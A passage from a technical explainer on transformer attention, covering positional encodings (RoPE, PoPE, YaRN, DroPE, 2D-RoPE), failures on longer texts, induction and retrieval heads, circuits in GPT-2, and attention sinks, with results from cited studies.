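where R now stands for the rotation of all pairs. The rotation between the query and A changes with the distance, so the model would have to process the query anew for every distance. DeepSeek's solution, which *Grouped Value Attention* (2026) also adopts, is to divide queries and keys into an unrotated part for content and a rotated part for position:

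qᵢ · kⱼ = qᵢᶜ · kⱼᶜ + qᵢᴾ · kⱼᴾ

The superscripts C and P mark the two parts. The shortcut still works for the content part. All heads share the rotated key, so it takes up little space in the cache.

Other models vary the encoding by layer. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) describes a design that alternates NoPE layers with RoPE layers limited to a window of nearby tokens, and reports that this design influenced Llama 4.

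### Separating content from position

In ordinary RoPE, the angles of a query and key affect both how well two tokens match and the distance at which their attention score is highest. A change in a word's meaning can therefore shift the distance at which a head attends to it most strongly. This also makes attention harder to explain, because a head may attend more to one word than another at some distances and less at others, as *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) warns.

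Gopalakrishnan and colleagues propose an alternative called PoPE, which removes the influence of content on the angles. It turns each component of a query or key into a positive length μ = ln(1 + eˣ), where x is the component's original value. The angle depends only on the position and on a constant that each head learns for each frequency:

sᵢⱼ ∝ Σᵣ μ(qᵢᵣ) μ(kⱼᵣ) cos((j − i)ωᵣ + δᵣ)

The sum runs over single components instead of pairs, so it has twice as many frequencies. Content can change how much each frequency contributes, but not the distance at which that frequency contributes most.

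RoPE models averaged 11% accuracy and PoPE models 95% on a task that requires finding a given letter in a string and then naming the letter a certain number of places to its left or right. The gains on ordinary text were much smaller. PoPE lowered perplexity from 21.55 to 21.33 in models with 124 million parameters and from 15.85 to 15.45 in models with 774 million. The advantage didn't shrink with size, but even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards.

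PoPE is also less flexible than RoPE. With RoPE, an adjective and a verb can attend most strongly at different distances within the same head because their queries have different angles. With PoPE, the distance at which each frequency contributes most is the same for every word, so words can differ only in how much weight they give each frequency. Results on ordinary text suggest that small models lose little from this restriction. The first implementation needs twice as much memory for queries and keys, though a version that computes the rotations as it goes could avoid most of the increase.

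## Why do models fail on texts longer than those they were trained on?

A model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens can process 4,096 tokens without any change to its parameters, but its performance usually drops sharply. One cause is that tokens late in the text have position vectors or rotation angles that never occurred in training. Another is that the softmax divides attention among more tokens, so a relevant token with the same lead in score gets a smaller share. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the other.

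### Positions the model has never seen

Learned position vectors fail most abruptly. Singh and colleagues trained single attention heads on random sequences of 8 to 16 tokens to copy the token just before the last one. With learned position vectors, accuracy was 100% within that range and about 7% on longer sequences, where guessing gives 5%. Training never uses the vector for position 30, for example, so that vector gets no gradient and keeps its random starting value. On longer sequences, the head attended most to a fixed position inside the training range, wherever the target was. Stretching the trained vectors over the longer sequence didn't help.

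With RoPE, the head still gave its highest weight to the right token in every run, and accuracy fell only to 83% at 48 tokens. Position affects a RoPE score only through the distance between tokens, so the target's positional advantage over a token at any given distance is the same in long and short sequences. No two tokens in training were more than 15 places apart, so the longer sequences did produce new rotation angles. These do harm only if they give a distant token a higher score than the target, which did not happen in these runs.

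Language models are more vulnerable because many of their heads use the slow pairs to match content. In a head with 128 components and a base of 10,000, trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, the fastest pair makes 652 turns over the length of a text, so training covers every angle on its circle. But 18 of the 64 pairs don't complete even one turn, and the slowest reaches only 0.47 radians. At 8,192 tokens it reaches 0.95 radians, twice the largest angle it reached in training. This is why the Gemma head that looks for apostrophes would attend to the wrong tokens at a distance of 16,000.

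### Dilution in numbers

Suppose that one relevant token's score is Δ higher than the scores of N other tokens, which are all equal. Its weight is

α = e^Δ / (e^Δ + N)

| Other tokens | Weight if Δ = 5 | Weight if Δ = 10 | Δ needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.597 | 0.995 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.129 | 0.957 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.688 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.181 | 11.5 |

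If a token's attention score is 5 higher than every other token's, it gets about 60% of the attention weight among 100 tokens but only about 1.5% among 10,000. To keep its weight, its lead must grow by ln 10 ≈ 2.3 each time the number of competing tokens grows tenfold. Training on short texts doesn't force a head to produce leads large enough for longer ones. One remedy is to multiply all scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the text's length, which widens every lead.

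In real heads the competitors' scores differ, but the pattern is similar. Singh and colleagues found that the inverse of the target's weight grew roughly in a straight line with the length L. For a target three places before the last token, the fit was

1/α = 1.00 + 0.0096 (L − 1)

which gives a weight of 0.87 at 16 tokens and 0.69 at 48. If the line continued to 1,000 tokens, the weight would be 0.09, though the experiment stopped at 48. Heads with a T5-style bias lost weight faster, and their accuracy fell from 100% to 44% while that of RoPE heads stayed at 100%. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the single bias that all distant tokens share.

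### Slowing the rotations

Most methods for extending a RoPE model deal with the unseen angles. If the new text is s times as long as the training texts, they multiply the frequency of each pair r by a factor γᵣ, so that the slow pairs stay within familiar angles:

Position interpolation: γᵣ = 1/s

NTK-aware scaling: γᵣ = s^(−2r/(dₖ − 2))

YaRN: γᵣ = (1 − κᵣ)/s + κᵣ

In YaRN, κᵣ depends on how many turns the pair makes within the training length. It is 0 for less than one turn and 1 for more than 32, and it rises in a straight line in between. For the head in the earlier example and a text four times as long (s = 4), the factors are:

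| Pair | Turns in 4,096 tokens | Position interpolation | NTK-aware scaling | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 652 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle (r = 32) | 6.5 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Slowest | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Position interpolation treats position 8,000 as position 2,000. This keeps all rotation angles within the range seen in training, but makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. In the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions, an error of one token now lowers the cosine from 1 to only 0.97, compared with 0.54 before interpolation. Heads that attend to the previous token depend on this drop to distinguish it from its neighbours.

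NTK-aware scaling, named after the neural tangent kernel (a theory of how networks learn), was proposed by a Reddit user called bloc97 in June 2023. It leaves the fastest pair unchanged and slows the others, the slowest most. It does this by raising the base, here from 10,000 to about 40,900. Some fairly slow pairs still go beyond their trained range. For example, one that made 0.87 of a turn in training would make 1.26 turns in the longer text. YaRN avoids this by fully interpolating every pair that made less than one turn in training, while leaving the fastest pairs unchanged.

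Developers normally follow such rescaling with some training on long texts. Gelberg and colleagues tested YaRN without this extra training. On texts up to twice the original training length, it kept perplexity constant, but so did cropping the text to its most recent part. The two methods did about equally badly on needle-in-a-haystack tests, which hide a short fact in a long filler text and ask the model for it. Both could find the fact when it was near the end of the text, but not when it was far from the question. As in Men and colleagues' experiments, good perplexity did not guarantee good retrieval.

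The same comparison can be made for SmolLM-360M, a small open model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. The needle was a seven-digit number in a text made from Paul Graham's essays, and the scores are averages over all needle positions. Cropping a text to half its length removes the needle half the time, so even a perfect reader of the remaining text would score about 50%. The first row of the table gives this ceiling, and the other rows give measured success rates in per cent. LongRoPE2 is a later rescaling method, and DroPE removes RoPE.

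| Method | 2 × training length | 4 × | 8 × |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, at best | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| NTK-aware scaling | 29.8 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| YaRN | 48.3 | 25.6 | 12.2 |
| LongRoPE2 | 44.2 | 26.2 | 16.5 |
| DroPE | 74.9 | 55.0 | 52.2 |

YaRN's scores are almost exactly those of a model that reads the last 2,048 tokens perfectly and ignores the rest.

Gelberg and colleagues consider this failure inevitable for any rescaling without further training. To keep the slowest pairs within familiar angles, a method has to multiply their frequencies by 1/s or less. But heads that match content rely on these pairs, and slowing them changes the attention scores, most of all for distant tokens. The argument assumes that unfamiliar angles have to be avoided, which wasn't true of the copying heads that Singh and colleagues studied. The direct evidence for the mechanism is thin because it comes from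 individual heads in one model with half a billion parameters. The retrieval scores are more convincing than the explanation for them, which doesn't account for why YaRN comes so close to cropping.

### Removing RoPE after training

NoPE models have no angles that could become unfamiliar, but they train more slowly. Gelberg and colleagues therefore propose DroPE, which uses RoPE for most of training, then removes it from every layer and briefly continues training at the original text length. They call this last phase recalibration.

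In their main experiment, they trained a model with 494 million parameters on 14 billion tokens with RoPE, then on another 2 billion without it. Its final perplexity was 21.73, practically the same as the 21.72 of a model that kept RoPE throughout. Removing RoPE halfway through training gave 22.42. They then tested retrieval at 2,048 tokens, twice the training length, with four needles in each text. The model had to return the numbers for several names (multi-query), the number for one name (multi-key), or all the numbers for one name (multi-value). The table gives success rates in per cent over 500 trials.

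| Model | Multi-query | Multi-key | Multi-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with position interpolation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with NTK-aware scaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| ALiBi | 5.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| NoPE | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| Mixed RoPE and NoPE layers | 5.2 | 25.6 | 20.6 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

DroPE came first on all three tasks, though it still failed more often than it succeeded. NoPE came close on two of them, and much of the gain therefore seems to come from not using RoPE at test time. RoPE's benefit to training seems to matter mainly for the multi-query task, where NoPE did poorly.

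DroPE also works on existing models. SmolLM-360M regained over 95% of its original performance after less than 5 billion tokens of recalibration, compared with 600 billion in its original training. After 20 billion tokens each, SmolLM-1.7B and Llama-2-7B with DroPE still outperformed the same models with rescaling methods on three long-text tasks, two question-answering and one summarisation. Llama-2-7B averaged 26.1 with DroPE, 21.9 with NTK-aware scaling, 19.1 with YaRN and 20.0 without any extension.

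DroPE doesn't solve dilution by itself. Gelberg and colleagues multiply the scores by a factor that they tune on held-out texts of the target length. For the model trained from scratch, the best factor was

β = 1 + 0.412 ln s

which widens every lead by 29% at twice the training length. For SmolLM-360M the coefficient was only 0.103. The model therefore needs no training on long texts, but it does need some long texts for tuning.

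DroPE's advantage over YaRN also depends heavily on the test. On LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, SmolLM-360M averaged 13.8 with DroPE and 13.1 with YaRN, a much smaller gap than in needle retrieval. Both scores are too low for the model to be much use on long documents. The comparison omits the training on long texts that usually follows YaRN. It shows that DroPE is better when such training is unavailable, and nobody has yet shown the same for models much larger than 7 billion parameters.

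### Which encoding extends best?

Experiments from 2026 disagree about this, largely because they tested different tasks. Singh and colleagues tested whether heads could find a token at a fixed, short distance. RoPE's fast-rotating pairs of dimensions can do that at any text length, since they have gone through all their angles many times during training. ALiBi could do it only for the nearest target. Needle retrieval requires matching by content over distances that did not occur in training, and RoPE scored zero on it.

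Models that use RoPE can fail even when the text does not exceed the training length, as they did in Nevermann and Gros's delayed-copying test. The models had apparently learned a rule too narrow to cover other delays, which is a different problem from unseen positions or dilution. Training on a wider range of delays helped, but the improvement was less than proportional to the added range.

Copying a string of variable length is harder, because the distance to the source depends on the string's length. Suppose a three-token separator stands between a string of n tokens and its copy. To produce any token of the copy, the model has to look back n + 2 places, or 12 for a string of 10 tokens and 102 for a string of 100. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, prove that no single layer with RoPE, ALiBi or NoPE can copy all binary strings of up to five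 tokens. Two layers with RoPE are enough in principle, but the RoPE model they trained mixed two methods. It worked out positions from the separator, and it searched for earlier places where the last few tokens were the same. The search goes wrong when the same sequence of tokens appears more than once in the string.

Models with RoPE, ALiBi, NoPE and a mixture of RoPE and NoPE were trained to copy strings of up to 100 tokens, and all failed on longer ones. Wen and colleagues therefore devised 2D-RoPE, which treats a text as a grid. Each line break starts a new row, and each token has a row number and a column number. Half of a head's components rotate according to the row number and half according to the column number. If the string and its copy are on separate lines, the token to copy is always one row up, at a fixed column offset, however long the string is. A one-layer model with 2D-RoPE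 copied perfectly at more than 1,000 times the training length, and a 12-layer model did so at 100 times.

They also pretrained language models on ordinary text and fine-tuned them to copy strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of strings that the models with 1.4 billion parameters copied without error.

| Encoding | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
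| 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |

A 350-million-parameter model with 2D-RoPE scored only 33.4% at 4K and 2.4% at 8K, so the encoding didn't guarantee the skill in a smaller model. The two encodings gave about the same scores on common-sense questions. The main weakness of 2D-RoPE is that it depends on line breaks. It lost most of its advantage when the separator was an asterisk, and a variant that learns its own row boundaries did better. The grid suits copying, lists and tables, but these results give no evidence that it helps a model find a fact in continuous prose.

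The widest comparison comes from Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They trained small transformers of three sizes with each of nine positional encodings on inputs of size 8 to 32, then tested them at sizes up to 256. A task counted as solved if at least one of five training runs stayed above 90% accuracy, adjusted for guessing, at every size. No encoding solved every task.

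Sinusoidal position vectors worked when the model had to output the symbol at a stated position. The formula supplies a vector for every position, and the stated positions were always among the first 20, which the models had seen in training. This result is therefore consistent with the failure of learned vectors in the study by Singh and colleagues. Relative encodings worked when the model had to find the last earlier occurrence of the current symbol and output the symbol that followed it. Absolute position is irrelevant to that task, but the model has to know which occurrence is nearest.

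Only NoPE solved the task of tracking nested brackets of one kind to any depth. A head can do this by averaging over all earlier tokens to compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a preference for certain distances would distort the average. But the success was fragile, as it came from a single training run of the medium-sized model, with a special token at the start of the text.

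Model size explains another part of the disagreement. In the experiments by Nevermann and Gros, NoPE extended best with residual streams of 512 numbers, but in much smaller models it struggled to learn the copying task even at the trained delays, while ALiBi and RoPE were more stable. This makes sense because a NoPE model has to use some of its capacity to construct the position information that other models are given. A ranking from tiny models can therefore understate NoPE's ability. Nevermann and Gros also reported the best of five runs for each encoding, and Altabaa and colleagues required only one success in five, so both studies are better evidence of what an encoding can achieve than of what a developer can expect from one expensive run.

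### RoPE for nearby tokens, NoPE for distant ones

In many open-weight models from late 2026, most layers attend only within a short window and use RoPE, while the rest attend to the whole text and have no positional encoding. Within a window of 2,048 tokens, distances and rotation angles never exceed those in training, and the number of tokens competing for attention is limited too. The full-attention layers can get information about word order that the windowed layers have added to the residual stream. They have no rotation angles to extend, but longer texts still dilute their attention.

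Raschka's gallery of model designs includes several models that use RoPE in their windowed layers and NoPE in their full-attention layers. Aleph Alpha's German-English model of 3 October 2026 has 40 windowed layers and 10 full-attention layers. Meta's multimodal model of 15 October has 46 windowed layers and 16 full-attention layers. The base model that Marin, an open research project, released on 17 November has 36 and 12, and its windowed layers rotate only half of each head's components. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also uses NoPE in its full-attention layers, but its other layers use linear attention, which processes tokens in order and so carries its own position information.

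Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, from August 2026, applies RoPE to part of each head in its full-attention layers. It handles 262,144 tokens as trained and a million with YaRN. Thinking Machines Lab's July 2026 model uses a learned bias for relative positions instead of RoPE.

The published tests give only modest support for mixing RoPE and NoPE. In the retrieval experiments by Gelberg and colleagues, a small mixed model did worse than plain NoPE on all three tasks, and in the copying experiments by Wen and colleagues, a mixture failed along with the standard encodings. But those models were trained only on short texts and then tested on long ones, and developers don't always need their models to do that. Domyn trained its Domyn Edge model, which has this mixed design, on sequences of up to 1,048,576 tokens and recommends using it with no more than 262,144.

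## What do individual attention heads do?

Some heads have functions that are easy to describe. In Gemma 7B, for example, one head attends to the previous token, and another attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe. Since 2019, researchers have described many such heads, at first by looking at where they attend and later by removing them or changing their inputs. Names such as "induction head" and "retrieval head" are now common, but each name comes from a particular test, and a head may behave differently on other text.

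### Heads that follow grammatical relations

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined the 144 heads of the smaller version of BERT. Four heads put, on average, more than half of their weight on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next token, which is possible because BERT has no causal mask.

Other heads seemed to link grammatically related words. Clark and colleagues tested this on newspaper sentences annotated for grammar. For each word, the head's prediction was the other word that received the most weight. They compared these predictions with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each relation. For direct objects, the rule picks the word two places to the left. The table gives the accuracy of the best head for several relations, in per cent.

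| Relation | Best head | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Article and its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| First and second noun of a compound | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The direct-object head beat the distance-based rule by the widest margin, so distance alone can't explain its pattern. For compound nouns, the best head did no better than a rule that picks the next word, so its high accuracy isn't evidence that it tracks grammar. No single head handled grammar as a whole. A small classifier that combined the weights of all heads with information about the words themselves found the right word 77% of the time, which suggests that the grammatical information is spread over many heads.

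One head also linked expressions that refer to the same person or thing, such as a name and a later pronoun. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for choosing the nearest mention with the same main word and 69% for a more elaborate set of rules.

All of this evidence comes from attention weights, so it doesn't show what these heads copy or whether BERT's predictions depend on it.

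### How an induction head works

In small models with two layers and no feed-forward parts, Elhage and colleagues found heads that continue repeated patterns, and they used the models' parameters to explain how these heads work. If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, such a head raises the score of B as the next token. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared, the head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears.

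A single head can't do this by matching identical tokens. At the second A, it would attend to the first A and copy A instead of B, the token that follows it. The embedding of B doesn't show that A came before it, so an earlier head has to add that information.

In the first step, a previous-token head at B attends to A and writes a transformed copy of A's embedding to the residual stream at B. If this head puts all its weight on the previous token and M is its OV map, the residual stream at B becomes

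x_B = e_B + M e_A

where e_A and e_B are the embeddings and all other contributions are left out. The second step takes place in a later layer, at the second A. There the induction head compares its query with the key at B. With G for the induction head's QK map, the score is

√dₖ · s = e_Aᵀ G (e_B + M e_A) = e_Aᵀ G e_B + e_Aᵀ G M e_A

The first term compares A with B, which may be unrelated. The second compares A with the copy of A that the earlier head wrote at B's position. If training has made the second term large when the two tokens match and small otherwise, the head attends to the token that followed the previous A. In the third step, the head's OV map copies B from that position, and the unembedding turns the copy into a higher score for B.

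This procedure doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are, so it also works for pairs that never occurred together in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses this property to define induction heads by their behavior on a sequence of random tokens given to a model twice. An induction head is any head that attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (*prefix matching*) and whose output raises the score of the token it attends to (*copying*).

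### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

Language models predict later tokens in a text better than early ones because they have more preceding text to use. This improvement, which requires no change to the parameters, is one meaning of *in-context learning*. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, and tracked it during the training of 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters.

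In models with more than one layer, the improvement jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 at some point between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability. Induction heads formed in the same short period. The improvement stayed small in one-layer models, which can't form induction heads in the usual way.

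Changes in individual predictions also fit this explanation. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models got better at predicting repeated names during this period but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" the previous two times.

The timing alone is only a correlation. Olsson and colleagues point out that models might at that moment learn to pass information between layers in general, which would make induction heads and other useful mechanisms possible at the same time. They therefore changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key of a token with the key of the one before it:

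k′ⱼ = λkⱼ + (1 − λ)kⱼ₋₁

where λ is a learned number between 0 and 1. The key at B now contains information about A without the help of an earlier head, so a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before.

The strongest evidence that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning comes from ablation, but only in small models. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models with feed-forward layers, removing them also clearly reduced it, but Olsson and colleagues were less certain that the heads accounted for most of it. They did not run ablations on their largest models, so the claim there rested on induction heads forming at about the same time as in-context learning improved, on similarities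 with small models, and on a few examples of individual heads.

Later ablations in larger models support a narrower claim. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used the other common meaning of in-context learning, which is solving a new task from examples in the prompt. Each prompt had ten examples, then an input for the model to answer.

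One study compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate. To find function-vector heads, the researchers shuffled the answers in the examples, then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples. If the right answer became more likely, that head carried information about the task.

Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. Removing induction heads at first seemed to reduce it too, but some of those heads also scored highly as function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top 2% of function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. On the measure Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models, although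 the difference shrank with size. The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The two kinds of head may also be connected through training, because many function-vector heads started out as induction heads and changed later.

Models depend heavily on induction heads when a task consists of spotting repeated patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on artificial token sequences, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted no better than chance without their induction heads, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

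### A circuit for choosing a name

To explain a whole prediction, researchers have to find out how heads work together. A *circuit* is a set of connected model components that produces a particular behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the circuit that predicts the next word after text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", the name that occurs only once. GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of cases. The correct name's score before the softmax was 3.56 higher on average, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

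Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a sentence, but replaced one head's output, on selected connections only, with its output for a similar sentence with three unrelated names. If the lead of the right name dropped, the head had contributed something through those connections. The circuit they found works roughly like this:

| Position | Heads | Where they attend | What they contribute |
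|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | Duplicate-token heads | First "John" | The name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Second "John" | Induction heads | "went", the token after the first "John" | The same information |
| "to" | S-inhibition heads | Second "John" | Queries that match "John" less well |
| "to" | Name movers | "Mary" | A higher score for "Mary" |

The S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") pass on what the earlier heads wrote at the second "John", and this changes the queries of the three name movers at "to". As a result, the name movers put an average of 0.59 of their weight on the right name. To check that the name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the residual stream at various names through each head's OV map and converted the result to token scores. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less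 than 20% for an average head. A few other heads lowered the score of the name they attended to, which may keep the model from being too confident.

The full circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced all other heads' outputs with averages, the correct name kept 87% of its lead over the wrong one. They then tested whether the model depends on repetition by inserting a sentence that repeats the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part where John gives something away. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" instead had no such effect, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

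Surprisingly, removing all three name movers at once reduced the lead by only 5%, because other heads took over copying the right name. Wang and colleagues selected the eight most influential and called them *backup name movers*. Before the removal, four of these already behaved much like name movers, while others did something different, such as attending equally to both names. Wang and colleagues suspected that this backup behaviour came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours models that still work without them.

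Backup heads make ablation results harder to interpret. Someone who removed only the name movers and saw a 5% drop might conclude that they hardly matter, even though they are the main heads that write the answer in the intact model. The same caution applies to the pruning studies.

The circuit is incomplete as well. Wang and colleagues removed groups of its heads from the full model and from the circuit alone, then compared the effects. The effects were similar for random groups, but a targeted search found groups for which they differed by up to 87% of the original lead, so the full model must have other ways of doing the task.

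### Retrieval heads

Finding a fact in a long document is closer to what people use language models for. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads responsible, using the needle-in-a-haystack test. While a model repeats the hidden sentence in its answer, they count a token as copied by a head if the head gives its highest weight to that same token inside the needle. The head's retrieval score is

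(number of needle tokens it copied) / (number of tokens in the needle)

A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called any head with an average above 0.1 a retrieval head. In models from four families, only about 3–6% of heads qualified, and roughly half or more scored zero. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still identifies retrieval heads in essentially this way.

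Blocking the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50, while blocking random other heads lowered scores much less. In one test, the needle was a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. With some retrieval heads blocked, the model's answer included the sandwich but not the park. With all of them blocked, the answer was still fluent but recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

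The heads also mattered outside the artificial test. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, blocking them reduced scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. Blocking them also hurt performance on reasoning tasks when the model wrote out its steps, probably because the model then has to refer back to the question and its earlier steps. It made little difference when the model answered directly, from what it had learned in training.

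Fine-tuned models had largely the same retrieval heads as their base models. The heads' retrieval scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and the models derived from it, but below 0.1 between models from different families.

The retrieval score doesn't distinguish retrieval heads from ordinary induction heads. Once a model has begun to repeat the needle, an induction head also attends to the token that comes next in the original, and copying that token raises the head's score. Retrieval differs in that the model must first find the needle, using a question that may share few words with it. The ablations show that the selected heads are needed for the task as a whole, but not which heads find the needle and which only continue copying it.

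### Heads with more than one job

Each of these labels comes from texts that researchers chose to bring out one behaviour. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic that instead shows where a head attends across a broad sample of text. They used it on a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had studied because it helps the model measure the width of a line and so tell when to start a new one. To do this, the head attends from one line break to the previous one.

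In the broader sample, the same head did two other things. Claude's tokenizer splits the years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second token to the first. It also attends from later to earlier parts of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Most of the examples fell into one of the three groups. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed a separate cluster for each behaviour, which makes it unlikely that all three are the same behaviour. Luger and colleagues have not yet split the head into three simpler ones that together reproduce it, which would be a stronger test.

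A head can do unrelated jobs because its queries and outputs have many components. It can write information about years in one direction and about line breaks in another, and later layers can separate the two.

A description of a head may identify its task correctly but be wrong about which inputs it handles. The year examples suggested that the head links the two parts of any year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues substituted different years into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor an analysis of the features involved had revealed this limit.

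### Different prompts, different circuits

A circuit may also be an average over prompts that the model handles differently. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the task with two names. For every head involved, they identified which earlier components caused it to attend where it did, and which directions in the residual stream they acted through. They then grouped prompts by how much their circuits overlapped.

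In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the correct name came first or second. The two groups often used the same heads, but one of the name movers received very different signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and another head wrote a matching signal at "to". This match made the name mover attend to "Kelly". When the correct name came first, the second-item signal could not identify it, and the circuit relied on more general cues about parallel structure.

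In Pythia-160M, the circuits varied more with the wording of the sentence than with the order of the names. In a multilingual model, English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts shared many components but had some signals of their own. The descriptions of the signals are tentative because a language model wrote them, and automatic grading accepted only 63% of those for GPT-2 small. The grouping of circuits doesn't depend on these descriptions, so the evidence that circuits differ between prompts is stronger than the explanation of how they differ.

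### What does the label "induction head" assert?

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that passes two tests on repeated random tokens, regardless of the mechanism it uses. In GPT-2, they saw signs of a second mechanism, which uses the model's position vectors. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one and attends there. This gives the same attention pattern as the mechanism that uses a previous-token head.

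The label "induction head" also does not specify what a head does on ordinary text. In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found one induction head that attends to the matching word in a translation of the same sentence, and another that attends to earlier examples of the same category. In the circuit for choosing a name, the induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John", as expected. But they contribute information about the first "John" to the answer, rather than a prediction of "went".

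A model may not need a head that shows a clear induction pattern. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added short copying exercises to the training texts of models with up to a billion parameters. The exercises reliably strengthened induction heads but did not consistently improve learning from examples. Removing the strongest induction heads did the most relative harm to models trained only on natural text, although the pattern was stronger in the models trained with the exercises. The exercises seem to have produced redundant induction heads.

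A label such as "induction head" may be more accurate for part of a head than for the whole head. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, divided the matrices of GPT-2 small into many small components. In one induction head, they found a query component that responds to names and a key component that responds to tokens following names. Deleting just this pair from the parameters suppressed the induction pattern in a task involving names. The components were still less specific than the full mechanism requires, since one represents "a token after a name" rather than "the token after John".

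Identifying a head as an induction head helps predict where it will attend when text repeats. Testing whether a model relies on that head for a particular answer requires ablating it on that kind of text. Even then, a small effect can mean that another head has taken over.

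## Why do many heads attend mostly to the first token?

An attention sink, usually the first token of a text, can take up a large share of a model's attention. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found that the first token received 46.7% of the attention weight on average across the layers of a 15-billion-parameter model, and 83% in one layer. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report a share of almost 80% for a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B. They also report that 80% of this model's heads form strong sinks, so the "almost 80%" may be a share of heads rather than of attention.

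The sink rate is the share of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold such as 0.3. It can differ widely from the average weight that all heads give the first token. If every head gave the first token a weight of 0.4, the sink rate would be 100% but the average weight only 40%.

### What happens without the first tokens

Xiao, Tian and colleagues coined the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), while trying to run a model indefinitely with a fixed amount of memory. The obvious method is to cache only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. When they tried this with Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book, the model's predictions became far worse once the first tokens had left the cache.

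| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

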